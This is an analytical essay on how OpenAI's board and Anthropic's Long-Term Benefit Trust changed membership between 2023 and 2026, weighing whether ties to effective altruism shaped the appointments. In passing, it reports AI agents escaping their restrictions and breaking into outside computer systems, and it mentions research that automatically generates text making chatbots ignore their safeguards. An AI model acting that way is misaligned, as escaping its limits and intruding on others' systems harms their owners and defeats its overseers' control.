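Where a belief came from matters when the only evidence for it is somebody's word. Outsiders can examine a record of an AI agent breaking into a company without knowing who paid for the investigation, but Christiano's estimates of the danger rest on his judgement. It is therefore reasonable to ask who taught him, who has paid him and how his past predictions turned out.

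Choosing a trustee also depends mostly on trusting someone's judgement, so it is not a fallacy to bring up a candidate's past jobs, friendships and obligations. But a critic has to connect them to something the trustee will decide. Robinson's job at the Centre for Effective Altruism was a fair reason to ask whether he would prefer directors whom the movement liked, because electing directors was his main task at Anthropic. But it gave no grounds for supposing that he put shrimp before families, and the Trust does not vote on such questions.

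## Who joined OpenAI's board after 2023, and why

Of the six people on OpenAI's board on the morning of 17 November 2023, only Altman and D'Angelo are directors today. Directors who have joined since include three financiers, a retired general and a former president of Sony Entertainment. After the March 2024 appointments, The Information described the old board as a "quirky group of academics and techies" with ties to movements like effective altruism, and the new directors as people with "strong governance and business chops". That description is fair, but OpenAI had reasons unrelated to effective altruism for wanting experienced directors, since it had just come close to losing nearly all its staff.

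### Signs of influence

OpenAI's stated reasons for choosing its new directors are the weakest evidence, because a company avoiding effective altruists would be unlikely to say so in a press release. Private messages are better evidence, and a list of rejected candidates would be better still. If OpenAI rejected someone with ties to effective altruism and then chose a person with similar experience and no such ties, the ties would be the most likely reason.

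Every appointment since November 2023 came after the dispute began, so the order of events alone does not show that the dispute influenced any of them, though a change of course soon after a specific criticism would be suggestive. The strength of other explanations also matters. If a company recruits a banker shortly before selling shares to the public, the share sale can explain the choice without any reference to effective altruism.

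### Arrivals and departures

OpenAI has announced eleven new directors since the dismissal, and two of them have already left.

| Date | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 17–22 November 2023 | Bret Taylor, former chair of Twitter's board, as chair; Larry Summers, economist and former Treasury secretary | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, McCauley, Toner |
| 8 March 2024 | Sue Desmond-Hellmann, physician and former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, lawyer and former president of Sony Entertainment; Fidji Simo, head of the grocery delivery company Instacart; Altman again | |
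| 13 June 2024 | Paul Nakasone, retired general and former head of the National Security Agency (NSA) | |
| 8 August 2024 | Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University | |
| 14 January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi, founder of the investment firm Global Infrastructure Partners | |
| After January 2025, exact date unclear | | Simo, who took an executive job at OpenAI |
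| 19 November 2025 | | Summers |
| July 2026 | David Vélez, founder of the Latin American digital bank Nubank; Robin Vince, head of the American bank BNY | |
| 9 September 2026 | Paul Christiano, AI alignment researcher | |

Since its restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI has had two boards, one for the OpenAI Foundation and one for the company the Foundation controls. Most directors sit on both. According to OpenAI, Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, votes only on the Foundation's board and attends the company's board meetings as an observer. Christiano has the same arrangement.

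The next table groups the directors by their main background.

| Main background | Before the dismissal | March 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own staff | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | Altman | Altman |
| Other companies and finance | D'Angelo, McCauley | D'Angelo, Taylor, Seligman, Simo | D'Angelo, Taylor, Seligman, Ogunlesi, Vélez, Vince |
| AI safety research or policy | Toner | Nobody | Kolter, Christiano |
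| Government or the military | Nobody | Summers | Nakasone |
| Medicine and philanthropy | Nobody | Desmond-Hellmann | Desmond-Hellmann |
| Has worked for or advised a movement organisation or its largest funder | Toner, McCauley | Nobody | Christiano |
| Total directors | 6 | 7 | 11 |

The March 2024 board looks most like the result of a purge, because it had no AI safety specialist and nobody with a career tie to effective altruism. But Summers liked the movement, and Desmond-Hellmann had spoken well of it. If OpenAI had been anxious to avoid any association with effective altruism, it could have found directors who had never praised it.

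Comparing the new board with the six directors of November 2023 also exaggerates the change, because three other directors had left earlier that year: the investor Reid Hoffman, the former congressman Will Hurd, and Shivon Zilis, an executive who worked with Musk. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* lists all three among the directors in OpenAI's tax filing for 2021. When OpenAI appointed financiers and people with government experience, it was partly replacing the kinds of directors it had recently lost.

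### The messages between Altman and Microsoft

On Tuesday 21 November 2023, while he was negotiating his return, Altman discussed possible directors by text with Microsoft executives Satya Nadella, Kevin Scott and Brad Smith, the company's president. The messages became evidence in Musk's lawsuit. GeekWire first reported on a version with most of the names blacked out. The names became public in May 2026, when Nadella testified at the trial.

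Scott gave his "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business. Scott had suggested William "Bing" Gordon, a video game industry veteran, until Nadella pointed out Gordon's connection to Amazon, where Gordon had been a director for 14 years. GeekWire reported that Nadella acknowledged in court that he objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI.

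The executives were much happier with candidates tied to Microsoft itself. Smith suggested Leslie Kilgore, a former marketing chief at Netflix. Scott found her "very reasonable", noting that she had been on the board of LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. He also proposed Jeff Weiner, LinkedIn's former chief executive. Scott offered to quit Microsoft for six months and serve on the board himself, though he added that he wasn't really serious, and Nadella rejected the idea.

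Most of the other candidates also came from big companies. Nadella proposed Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board the following March, and Ursula Burns, the former head of Xerox. Smith proposed Anne Sweeney, a former Disney television executive. Scott liked Belinda Johnson, formerly of Airbnb, and his own suggestions included executives from Eventbrite and LiveOps and the co-chair of Human Rights Watch. He also suggested the president of Coinbase, whose chief executive had just speculated about an effective altruist coup. Because his list was so varied, that one name is weak evidence that he meant to send a message about effective altruism.

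None of the messages GeekWire quotes mentions effective altruism. Competition with Microsoft explains both vetoes, as Nadella confirmed under oath, though the admission was awkward for a company accused of having too much influence over a charity's board. Nadella had also feared that OpenAI's staff would leave for a competitor, which he called the worst outcome, so his dislike of candidates from Google and Amazon is understandable.

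Nobody proposed a candidate from the movement, so the messages can't show how Microsoft would have treated one. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety. Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem. He wanted a board with "the right sort of maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up", and he called the old board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city".

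The simplest reading is that Nadella was looking for people who had run large organisations, and that he gave no thought to safety. "Maturity" might have been a polite way of excluding people like Toner, but the candidates didn't include a former aviation regulator or nuclear inspector either, who would have brought safety experience without any link to effective altruism.

Microsoft's power over the result is also easy to overestimate. GeekWire called the exchange "something closer to a shadow veto", and Musk's lawyers treated it as proof of Microsoft's influence. Nadella replied that Altman had started the conversation and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Microsoft did not get its way over Summers. Smith thought him smart but "so mercurial", and warned Altman that his future would be in Summers' hands. Altman also seemed unhappy with the arrangement, saying "it's bullshit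 but i want to save this", but he accepted it and asked whether the others could live with it. Nadella responded by asking if he could call Summers that night.

The directors who had dismissed Altman also helped choose the new board. Fortune (2023) reported on the Sunday that they had agreed in principle to step down and were vetting possible successors. They could have insisted on a researcher who shared Toner's beliefs about AI, but they settled for Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. They were in a very weak position by then, but a board that put effective altruist doctrine above everything else still seems unlikely to have accepted that outcome.

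### The empty seats of 2023

Before the dismissal, the directors had disagreed for months about who should fill the three empty seats. Willison (2023) quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who explains the deadlock by how seats were filled. OpenAI's directors chose their own colleagues, so whoever won the next appointment could win all the later ones. This explanation is simpler than the possibility that Altman and Brockman refused candidates for worrying about AI risk. Refusals on those grounds would be good evidence that the dispute shaped the board even before the public heard of it.

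Gwern thought that Altman wanted Toner out so he could fill the board's empty seats with people who agreed with him, and that her paper about Anthropic was a pretext. If Altman could count on Brockman and believed he could count on Sutskever, he would have expected three votes out of six, which was not enough to appoint anyone. Without Toner, he would have expected a majority of three out of five. Three votes were also too few to remove her, so he would have needed a fourth director's support or her resignation.

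On Gwern's account, each side had reason to reject any candidate who seemed likely to join the other, whatever that candidate thought about AI. Gwern was inferring Altman's motives from the outside, and Sutskever proved an unreliable ally, but the vote count would still have been obvious to everyone on the board.

According to a second-hand account of reporting in The Wall Street Journal, Sutskever took part in a Slack conversation about the need to purge everyone connected to effective altruism. If that is accurate, people inside OpenAI saw the ties as a liability before any investor complained about them in public. That would make Toner's position on the board harder to defend on grounds of reputation alone. It wouldn't explain who replaced her, though, and Sutskever soon voted with her to dismiss Altman.

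### The revolt, the investors and the need for experience

The employees' letter demanded that the whole board resign, which is enough to explain why Toner and McCauley left. It also suggested Taylor and Hurd as new independent directors. Sutskever lost his seat too, although he had signed the letter and had no tie to effective altruism beyond a shared belief about AI. Of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, only D'Angelo stayed, which is weak evidence that effective altruism affected the choice. If it had played no part, there would still have been an even chance that the director who stayed was one of the two without clear ties.

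Investors were pressing for the same thing. Fortune (2023) repeated a report in Forbes that they planned to team up with Microsoft to threaten lawsuits and withhold computing power. By Saturday evening Microsoft had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary to support Altman, and it estimated that taking on OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion. Some of these investors blamed effective altruism. Khosla wrote in *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence* that "The wrong boards can damage companies". But Microsoft had received only 10 to 15 minutes' warning that its most important partner was dismissing its chief executive, and it would have wanted a different board whatever the directors believed.

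Fortune (2023) wrote that Altman had "secured a more favorable board", and it was certainly more favourable than the one that had dismissed him. But his complaint about the deal suggests that he didn't choose the board freely, and he didn't regain his own seat until March 2024, after the WilmerHale review.

The first complaints about the new directors were about diversity and AI expertise, and had little to do with their philosophy. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the board, already all white, was now also all male, and quoted Greg Lau, who advises companies on their boards, saying that it needed people more steeped in AI. Altman and Taylor had promised a more diverse board with experience "from technology to safety to policy".

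The three newcomers of March 2024 were all women, which answered the first complaint, but none was known for work on AI or for opinions about its risks, so the second still stood. OpenAI said in *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* that it chose them for their experience of leading global organisations and dealing with complicated regulation. Seligman had been at Sony during the large cyberattack of 2014, and Simo had taken Instacart public in 2023. Desmond-Hellmann had been a director of Facebook's parent company and sat on the board of the drug maker Pfizer.

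OpenAI may have chosen these three directors for their experience, since the old board had dismissed its chief executive without preparing for the reaction. It may also have wanted to prevent anyone from calling its directors a sect again. Either motive could have led to the same choices, so the appointments alone don't show which one mattered. The need for experience is the stronger explanation, because WilmerHale, Sutskever and Nadella had all criticized how the old directors handled the dismissal. Effective altruists with thirty years in large companies might have satisfied these critics.

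The change in OpenAI's board could make it more credible to Microsoft but less credible to people who study the dangers of AGI, as Daniel Kokotajlo's reaction shows. Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that he was already worried about the company's culture when three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats. "That sort of sealed the deal", he said, though he admitted that he didn't know what had gone on behind the scenes.

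### Washington and Wall Street

OpenAI wanted Summers for his ties to both places, according to *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* (Metz, 2025). He was one of two members of the committee that oversaw the inquiry into Altman's dismissal. In November 2025 a committee of the US House of Representatives released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and Summers resigned, saying he was "deeply ashamed" of having kept in touch. His departure was unrelated to effective altruism.

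Nakasone's appointment drew the strongest objection because he had run the NSA until four months earlier. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked the agency's documents in 2013, called it "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth". Roytburg (2024), in *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision*, also quotes his claim that there is only one reason to put an NSA director on a board, by which he presumably meant surveillance.

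Snowden offered no evidence about Nakasone's plans. He inferred Nakasone's loyalty from a past job, as critics had done with Toner, but with much more certainty. It is still reasonable to ask what a former NSA director might do for the agency, because OpenAI holds the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people.

The reason OpenAI (2024) gave was cybersecurity, including protecting its models from theft. This is plausible, since few people have more experience defending computers against foreign governments. Sun Journal noted that OpenAI was trying to quell criticism of its security practices at the time. A general whom Trump had appointed in 2018 could also be useful in Washington whoever won the election that November. None of these explanations depends on the dispute about effective altruism, although OpenAI may also have welcomed the chance to appoint a four-star general after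 repeated criticism that its directors were unworldly.

The financiers' appointments are even easier to explain. When Ogunlesi joined, OpenAI needed enormous sums for data centres, and it stressed his knowledge of infrastructure and finance (OpenAI, 2025). Maginative's *Adebayo Ogunlesi Joins OpenAI’s Board of Directors* adds that OpenAI was then working on the restructuring that would make it more attractive to investors. The OpenAI Foundation cited Vélez and Vince's record of leading global institutions through technological change. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) offers a compatible explanation, connecting their appointments to a possible stock market listing in 2027.

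All three have ties to the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Vince spent 26 years there, Vélez worked there early in his career, and Ogunlesi used to be its lead director. More of OpenAI's directors have therefore worked for or governed Goldman Sachs than have ever worked for an effective altruist organisation. Such ties are normal when a board recruits from finance, but they would matter if the board had to choose a bank to run the share sale, much as Toner's links to Anthropic mattered when the board discussed a merger.

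### Kolter

Kolter's appointment fits the pattern least. OpenAI chose him in August 2024 for his expertise in AI safety, a subject it had supposedly abandoned. He had developed early methods for proving that a neural network will give the same answer when someone slightly alters its input. In 2023 his team found a way to automatically generate text that gets chatbots to ignore their safeguards. He told a reporter that larger AI systems would require more automation in safety testing, according to The Bradford Era (2024).

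The timing of Kolter's appointment suggests that it was a response to critics who thought OpenAI was neglecting safety. The company had disbanded its main team for controlling very capable AI in the spring, and several of that team's leaders had quit. NDTV's *OpenAI Appoints Veteran AI Safety Professor Zico Kolter To Board* (2024) described increasing scrutiny of the company. In OpenAI's announcement, Taylor praised Kolter's "deep technical understanding". The company also lacked an outside director who could judge a safety evaluation, and it would have needed one even without the criticism.

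So OpenAI was not avoiding everyone who worked on safety, but it might still have been avoiding effective altruists. Kolter would have suited that aim. He is a professor with many technical papers and no known post in the movement, and he had not signed the 2023 statement on extinction. He does have a link by the loose standards that some journalists applied to D'Angelo: he co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, with Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety published that statement. But OpenAI could also have chosen Kolter by looking for the best available expert on attacks against chatbots, without considering ties to effective altruism at all.

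### Christiano

Christiano's appointment is much harder to explain if OpenAI was still avoiding effective altruists in 2026. He had old ties to Open Philanthropy and Dario Amodei, and had helped oversee Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, as a member of its Trust until April 2024. OpenAI appointed him even though ties to Microsoft's rivals had been enough to rule out Greene and Gordon in 2023.

He had also made his opinion of the industry plain. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) quotes his statement that he was joining because "if OpenAI rises to the occasion we could significantly reduce risk". The OpenAI Foundation presented his independence as an advantage, saying its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Three years earlier, a spokesman had denied that any outside director was an effective altruist.

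OpenAI's announcement covers Christiano's research at OpenAI, the Alignment Research Center and his work for the federal government's AI testing centre "spanning two administrations", but it leaves out Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. When Toner joined in 2021, OpenAI listed her job at Open Philanthropy among her qualifications. A short biography has to omit something, and Christiano's advisory work was old, but his time as an Anthropic trustee was recent and directly relevant to overseeing an AI company. The omission is a small sign that OpenAI now wanted his expertise without a public association with effective altruism, though it may simply not have wanted to mention a competitor.

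The timing of the appointment is consistent with a response to the scrutiny OpenAI was under after its AI agents escaped their restrictions and broke into outside computer systems. Axios also connected the appointment to warnings from AI leaders that AI was advancing faster than safety work. A researcher had resigned from Anthropic the day before the appointment, in protest at what he considered irresponsible development, but that can't have been the cause because recruiting a director takes longer than a day.

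A deadline may have mattered more to Christiano's appointment. As part of its restructuring on 28 October 2025, OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would join Kolter in sitting only on the Foundation's board. Christiano took such a seat seven weeks before the deadline. The Foundation said his appointment built on the structure set up in October, including commitments connected to reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The promise explains why OpenAI needed someone for this kind of seat, but not why it chose a person who thinks the industry is on course for unacceptable danger, since it could have moved Desmond-Hellmann there instead.

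Christiano has a conventional conflict of interest. He remains a senior adviser at the government centre that evaluates AI models, so he could judge the products of the company he helps to oversee. The Foundation announced that he will recuse himself at the centre from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This deals with the conflict, but it also keeps one of the government's best evaluators away from evaluations.

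His power over the company is also limited. He and Kolter can work through the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI, but neither has a vote on the company's nine-member board. The Foundation can replace any of those directors, but if that takes a simple majority of its own eleven-member board, Christiano and Kolter would have to persuade four of the other nine members, all of whom also sit on the company's board.

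## Who replaced Anthropic's first trustees, and why

Christiano is the only specialist in keeping advanced AI under control that Anthropic's Trust has ever had. When he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, the Trust had gone more than two years without one. Shah, who used to help run GiveWell, is the only one of the five founding trustees who remains, and he still chairs the Trust. The other trustees are the head of a Washington think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and an astrophysicist.

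### Departures and arrivals

| Date | Change | Anthropic's stated reason | Trustees afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | Possible conflicts with RAND's policy work | 4 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | Government job in AI safety | 3 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine joins, head of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | National security experience | 4 |
| January 2026 | Bahl and Robinson leave | End of their terms | 2 |
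| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins, former justice of California's Supreme Court | Experience in law, governance and international affairs | 3 |
| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke joins, former chair of the Federal Reserve | Knowledge of economics and crises | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | Executive job at Anthropic | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins, Harvard astrophysicist | Scientific rigour, experience of running large projects | 4 |

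The Trust should have five members, but it has not had five since Matheny left, about three months after Anthropic introduced the first trustees. Kingston, a business ethics professor who follows the company's governance, wondered in 2026 whether investors had used their supermajority to shrink the Trust. Kahn reported that Stubbs took one of two open seats, so they probably had not.

Anthropic explained the first two departures in a statement that *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes. Matheny stepped down to "preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work. Christiano left to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, the federal government's testing centre for AI models. The trustees were to elect replacements "in due course". The first, Fontaine, joined eighteen months after Matheny left.

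Anthropic said only that Bahl and Robinson had "concluded their terms". Both had served for more than two years, so their fellow trustees must have renewed their one-year terms at least once. Nobody has said whether they wanted to stop or whether the other trustees decided against another renewal. In their farewell statements, Bahl praised how seriously Anthropic's leaders took safety, and Robinson was grateful that the company remained with people who cared about its mission. People often write such things even when they leave on bad terms, so the statements don't show why either trustee left.

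### The directors the Trust elected

| Director | Background | On the board | Trustees in office at the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Kreps | Head of the software company Confluent | May 2024 to May 2026 | Shah, Bahl, Robinson |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Since May 2025 | Shah, Bahl, Robinson |
| Chris Liddell | Former Trump White House official | Since February 2026 | Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar |
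| Vas Narasimhan | Head of the drug company Novartis | Since April 2026 | Shah, Fontaine, Cuéllar |

Liddell's row is an inference that loops made by elimination. Kingston thinks Anthropic was probably counting Daniela Amodei instead of Liddell when it announced the Trust's majority in April 2026.

loops presumes that Kreps resigned over a conflict of interest, but that is a guess, and nobody had replaced him by early October. Anthropic's *Announcements*, the company's list of its own news, shows no new director or trustee between 28 October and 10 November, when Anthropic began presenting its shares to investors. It isn't clear whether anyone has filled either vacancy since.

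The last column of the table counts against the view that effective altruists captured the Trust. Shah, Bahl and Robinson were its only members when it elected Kreps and Hastings. Two of the three had worked for movement organisations, and Robinson was running the Centre for Effective Altruism. They chose a businessman both times, though they could have elected an alignment researcher. Shah was proud enough of these choices to mention them when he thanked the two departing trustees in January.

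The old trustees may have thought a successful executive would defend the mission better because investors would listen to him, or Anthropic's leaders may have talked them into choosing one. Either way, the board's move towards business began under the old trustees and continued under the new ones, so the four directors' careers alone don't show when the Trust's membership changed.

### The count in 2023 and in 2026

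| Who counts | Founding trustees, 2023 | Trustees in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Holds an office in a movement organisation | 1 of 5: Robinson | 0 of 4 |
| Narrow definition: has held one, or has worked for or advised such an organisation or its largest funder | 3 of 5: Robinson, Shah, Christiano | 1 of 4: Shah |
| Wide definition: or has an employer that received its donors' money | 5 of 5 | At least 2 of 4: Shah, Fontaine |

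Fontaine counts under the wide definition because Open Philanthropy has funded some of CNAS's work on AI. Stubbs may well count too, since a university as large as Harvard takes grants from nearly every big foundation, which is a good reason not to rely on the wide definition. Under the narrow definition, the share of trustees who count has fallen from 60% to 25%, or from 40% to zero if Shah's GiveWell job is excluded.

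The share of trustees with effective altruist ties, under the narrow definition, rose to three of four when Matheny left. It fell to two of three when Christiano left, which was still higher than at the founding. It then fell to half when Fontaine joined in June 2025 and to a third in January 2026.

None of this measures how worried a trustee is about AI risk. A critic who sorted the trustees by their links to effective altruism would have found Bernanke reassuring, but Kingston mentions that Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everybody. The endorsement may mean only that he thinks people should read the book.

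### Whether the dispute caused the change

Robinson remained a trustee for about two years after early 2024, when Altman's dismissal was still recent and Robinson was taking over the organisation with "Effective Altruism" in its name. If the trustees or the founders had been trying to distance themselves from effective altruism, they would have wanted him to leave then. Anthropic's announcement of his departure also gave his job title in full, which a company hoping to hide the connection would not do.

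Christiano left for a government job, which he did take, so his departure needs no other explanation. Matheny's is a little less clear. He left a month after the OpenAI crisis, and RAND had received Open Philanthropy grants that year, so he or Anthropic may have worried about press coverage of effective altruism's influence. But the conflict of interest Anthropic cited was real. Matheny ran RAND, which advises the government on AI, while helping to choose the directors of a company the government might regulate.

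Anthropic has not applied that reasoning consistently. Fontaine runs a think tank that also publishes on AI policy, and Cuéllar was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another policy institute, for most of his time as a trustee. RAND does far more research under government contract than either institution, which may be why Matheny had to leave and Fontaine can stay, but no other reason is apparent.

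The only evidence that the dispute influenced the appointments is their timing, which is fairly weak evidence. Fontaine joined in the same year that Daniela Amodei called effective altruism an outdated term. Robinson left five weeks before Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind the movement's rhetoric, although Trump's allies had been complaining about the company for longer. No rejected candidate has spoken publicly, and nobody has published private messages about the choices like those between Altman and Microsoft.

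The other explanations also rest mostly on timing. Fontaine's appointment has a stated reason and a commercial one, and both concern national security. He had worked at the National Security Council and the State Department and served on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon. Anthropic said his appointment addressed the growing overlap between AI and geopolitical risk. The company was also building up its sales to American defence and intelligence agencies, which later led to its fight with Hegseth. The appointment is consistent with wanting a trustee who knew the Pentagon either to help the company sell there or to tell the founders when a sale was a bad idea.

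Bernanke joined on 9 July 2026, weeks after Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft of its share prospectus. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, called him "a rare institutional heavyweight" for a structure that critics still question, and thought the appointment was a deliberate signal. Few names would do more to reassure investors who didn't know the trustees. But Anthropic said it chose him because AI may change the economy more than any technology in modern history, which is a sensible reason given that Bernanke won a Nobel Prize for his work on banks and financial crises. Anthropic could have wanted him for his expertise and also welcomed the effect on investors.

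The trustees appointed Stubbs, an astrophysicist, five days before Anthropic published its prospectus. The share sale may explain the timing but not the choice, since an astrophysicist is not an obvious person to reassure investors.

Relations with the Trump administration are the weakest explanation for the choice of new trustees. Cuéllar had worked in Barack Obama's White House, and none of the new trustees is known as a Trump ally. The explanation fits Liddell, a director, better. He joined two weeks before Hegseth's post, when a former Trump official might have seemed very useful, though Anthropic could also have wanted him for other reasons.

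The dispute may still have made the trustees slower to consider anyone from an effective altruist organisation. That hesitation would be ordinary and would leave no evidence. But most of these appointments can be adequately explained without it.

### Cuéllar's change of employer

Critics of effective altruist overseers usually assume that someone with an established public career would be more independent. Cuéllar was a good test of this assumption because he had no known post in the movement and did not need Anthropic for money or reputation. He had been a judge on California's highest court, served under three presidents, and chaired the board of a large foundation.

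He was a trustee for six and a half months. On 4 August 2026 Anthropic announced that he had left the Trust to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. He reports to Daniela Amodei, and one of his tasks is to find common ground with the Trump administration, according to Dastin in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*. In the spring, as a trustee, he had been helping to elect directors who could dismiss Amodei's brother.

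Nothing suggests that he did anything improper. When he became a trustee in January, he was planning to leave Carnegie in the summer and run two programmes at Stanford, so he probably did not join the Trust in the hope of a job at Anthropic. He also gave up the trusteeship before starting the job. But nobody outside the company knows when talks about the job began. If they began in May, he would have had a reason to keep Daniela Amodei happy for the next two or three months, while one of the Trust's board seats was empty and the trustees were choosing Bernanke.

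Regulators have the same problem with officials who later work for companies they used to inspect, and some governments make those officials wait a year or two first. Anthropic has not announced a similar rule for trustees. Such a rule would be easy to adopt and would do more to keep trustees independent of management than checking whether a candidate once spoke at an effective altruism conference.

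Of the five trustees who have left, only one is known to have gone to work for Anthropic, and that trustee had no tie to effective altruism. Fame makes a person harder to bully, but it also makes them more useful to hire. Still, one case can't show that eminent people are less independent than effective altruists, and Christiano's friendship with Dario Amodei was a serious weakness too.

The company also seems to expect practical help from sitting trustees. Anthropic wrote that Bernanke would "lend his insight to our economic research", and Daniela Amodei said his judgement would help the company better anticipate AI's effects on workers. Advising is part of a trustee's job, but a person who spends most of the year helping a team with its research will find it harder to vote for a director whom the team's managers dread.

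### Stubbs

Stubbs made his career in science, so it is too simple to say that business and government replaced effective altruism on the Trust. He belonged to one of the teams that discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and was the first project scientist of what is now the Rubin Observatory in Chile. His link to government is part-time, through JASON, a group of scientists who advise it on defence and technology. None of the four trustees made a career in a company. Shah runs a health charity, Fontaine runs a think tank, and Bernanke was a professor for two decades before he went to the Federal Reserve. The shift to business happened on Anthropic's board, which has a different job from the Trust.

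His independence from Anthropic is a separate matter. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that until October he was senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, where he helped its members get access to several companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. The dean announced that he was giving up the role on 1 October, and he became a trustee less than three weeks later. His successor as adviser had spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic. Cuéllar has sat on Harvard's highest governing body since 2019.

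This tie is much weaker than the ones that troubled the Delaware judge in the Oracle case, because Harvard is Anthropic's customer, and customers are free to criticize their suppliers. Even so, Stubbs remains on the faculty's committee on generative AI, and he should recuse himself if it has to compare Claude with a competitor's model.

Stubbs's response to The Harvard Crimson is a smaller matter but more worrying. When the newspaper asked him for comment, he directed all inquiries to Anthropic. A trustee is there to check the company, so it would be better if the company's press office did not speak for him. However, new appointees often refer questions this way, and he may have just been busy.

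### Two verdicts on the new membership

Anthropic argues that the Trust has become broader. When Bernanke joined in July 2026, it described the trustees' collective experience as "global health, national security, law, policy, and economics", which leaves out AI safety. Three months later, the prospectus said the Trust was "intended to operate" with trustees who had expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. This repeats, almost word for word, Anthropic's 2023 description of the founding trustees, who included Christiano. The July list more accurately described the trustees in office in October 2026.

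Mowshowitz's less flattering verdict is "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Kingston had come to a similar view before Stubbs joined, thinking that the trustees might cover foreign policy and economic disruption well but were weaker on alignment and the loss of control over AI. He also quoted an earlier comment by the critic who wrote *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. That critic found it "maybe quite concerning" that the Trust's two AI safety experts had left and not been replaced by similar experts, while the Trust put people from outside the field on the board.

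Both verdicts are right about the membership, but they disagree about what the Trust is for. Its most important power is electing directors, and a person can judge character and nerve without knowing how to train a model. Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve, which has to make decisions politicians hate. His fame also gives the Trust influence beyond its formal powers. If he resigned and said that Anthropic had become reckless, it would be front-page news the next morning, and the share price would probably fall. A resignation by Robinson would have caused a stir mainly on the effective altruism movement's forum. OpenAI's directors in 2023 had far less standing than Bernanke, and their own staff ignored them.

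The threat works only if the trustee knows when to use it, which means somebody has to read the safety evaluations Anthropic has promised the trustees and notice what is missing. A trustee without technical knowledge can ask an outside expert, but must first suspect that something is wrong. The people best placed to explain an odd result are the company's own researchers. Stubbs may be more useful here than his field suggests. He has spent decades deciding whether faint signals are real, and has written about how to reproduce research when an AI model gives different answers to the same question. That is close to one of the problems in testing models, though it is different from knowing how a model might deceive its testers.

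The board could supply some of the missing knowledge instead. KSL reports that Narasimhan and Liddell make up its safety and risk committee. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he has experience proving to a sceptical regulator that a product is safe. But he gained it as the seller, and drug trials follow agreed methods, which AI developers mostly lack. Neither man has a background in AI safety.

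The Trust lost Christiano, its one specialist in controlling AI, in April 2024. Robinson and Bahl, who left 21 months later, were charity executives, and their departure took away very little knowledge of how AI systems fail, though critics sometimes talk as if the Trust lost its expertise when its effective altruists left. Their successors could have included a safety researcher with no connection to effective altruism. OpenAI had found one in Kolter, and there are many more such people now than in 2023. At the last known count, the trustees had one vacancy to fill among themselves and another on the board.
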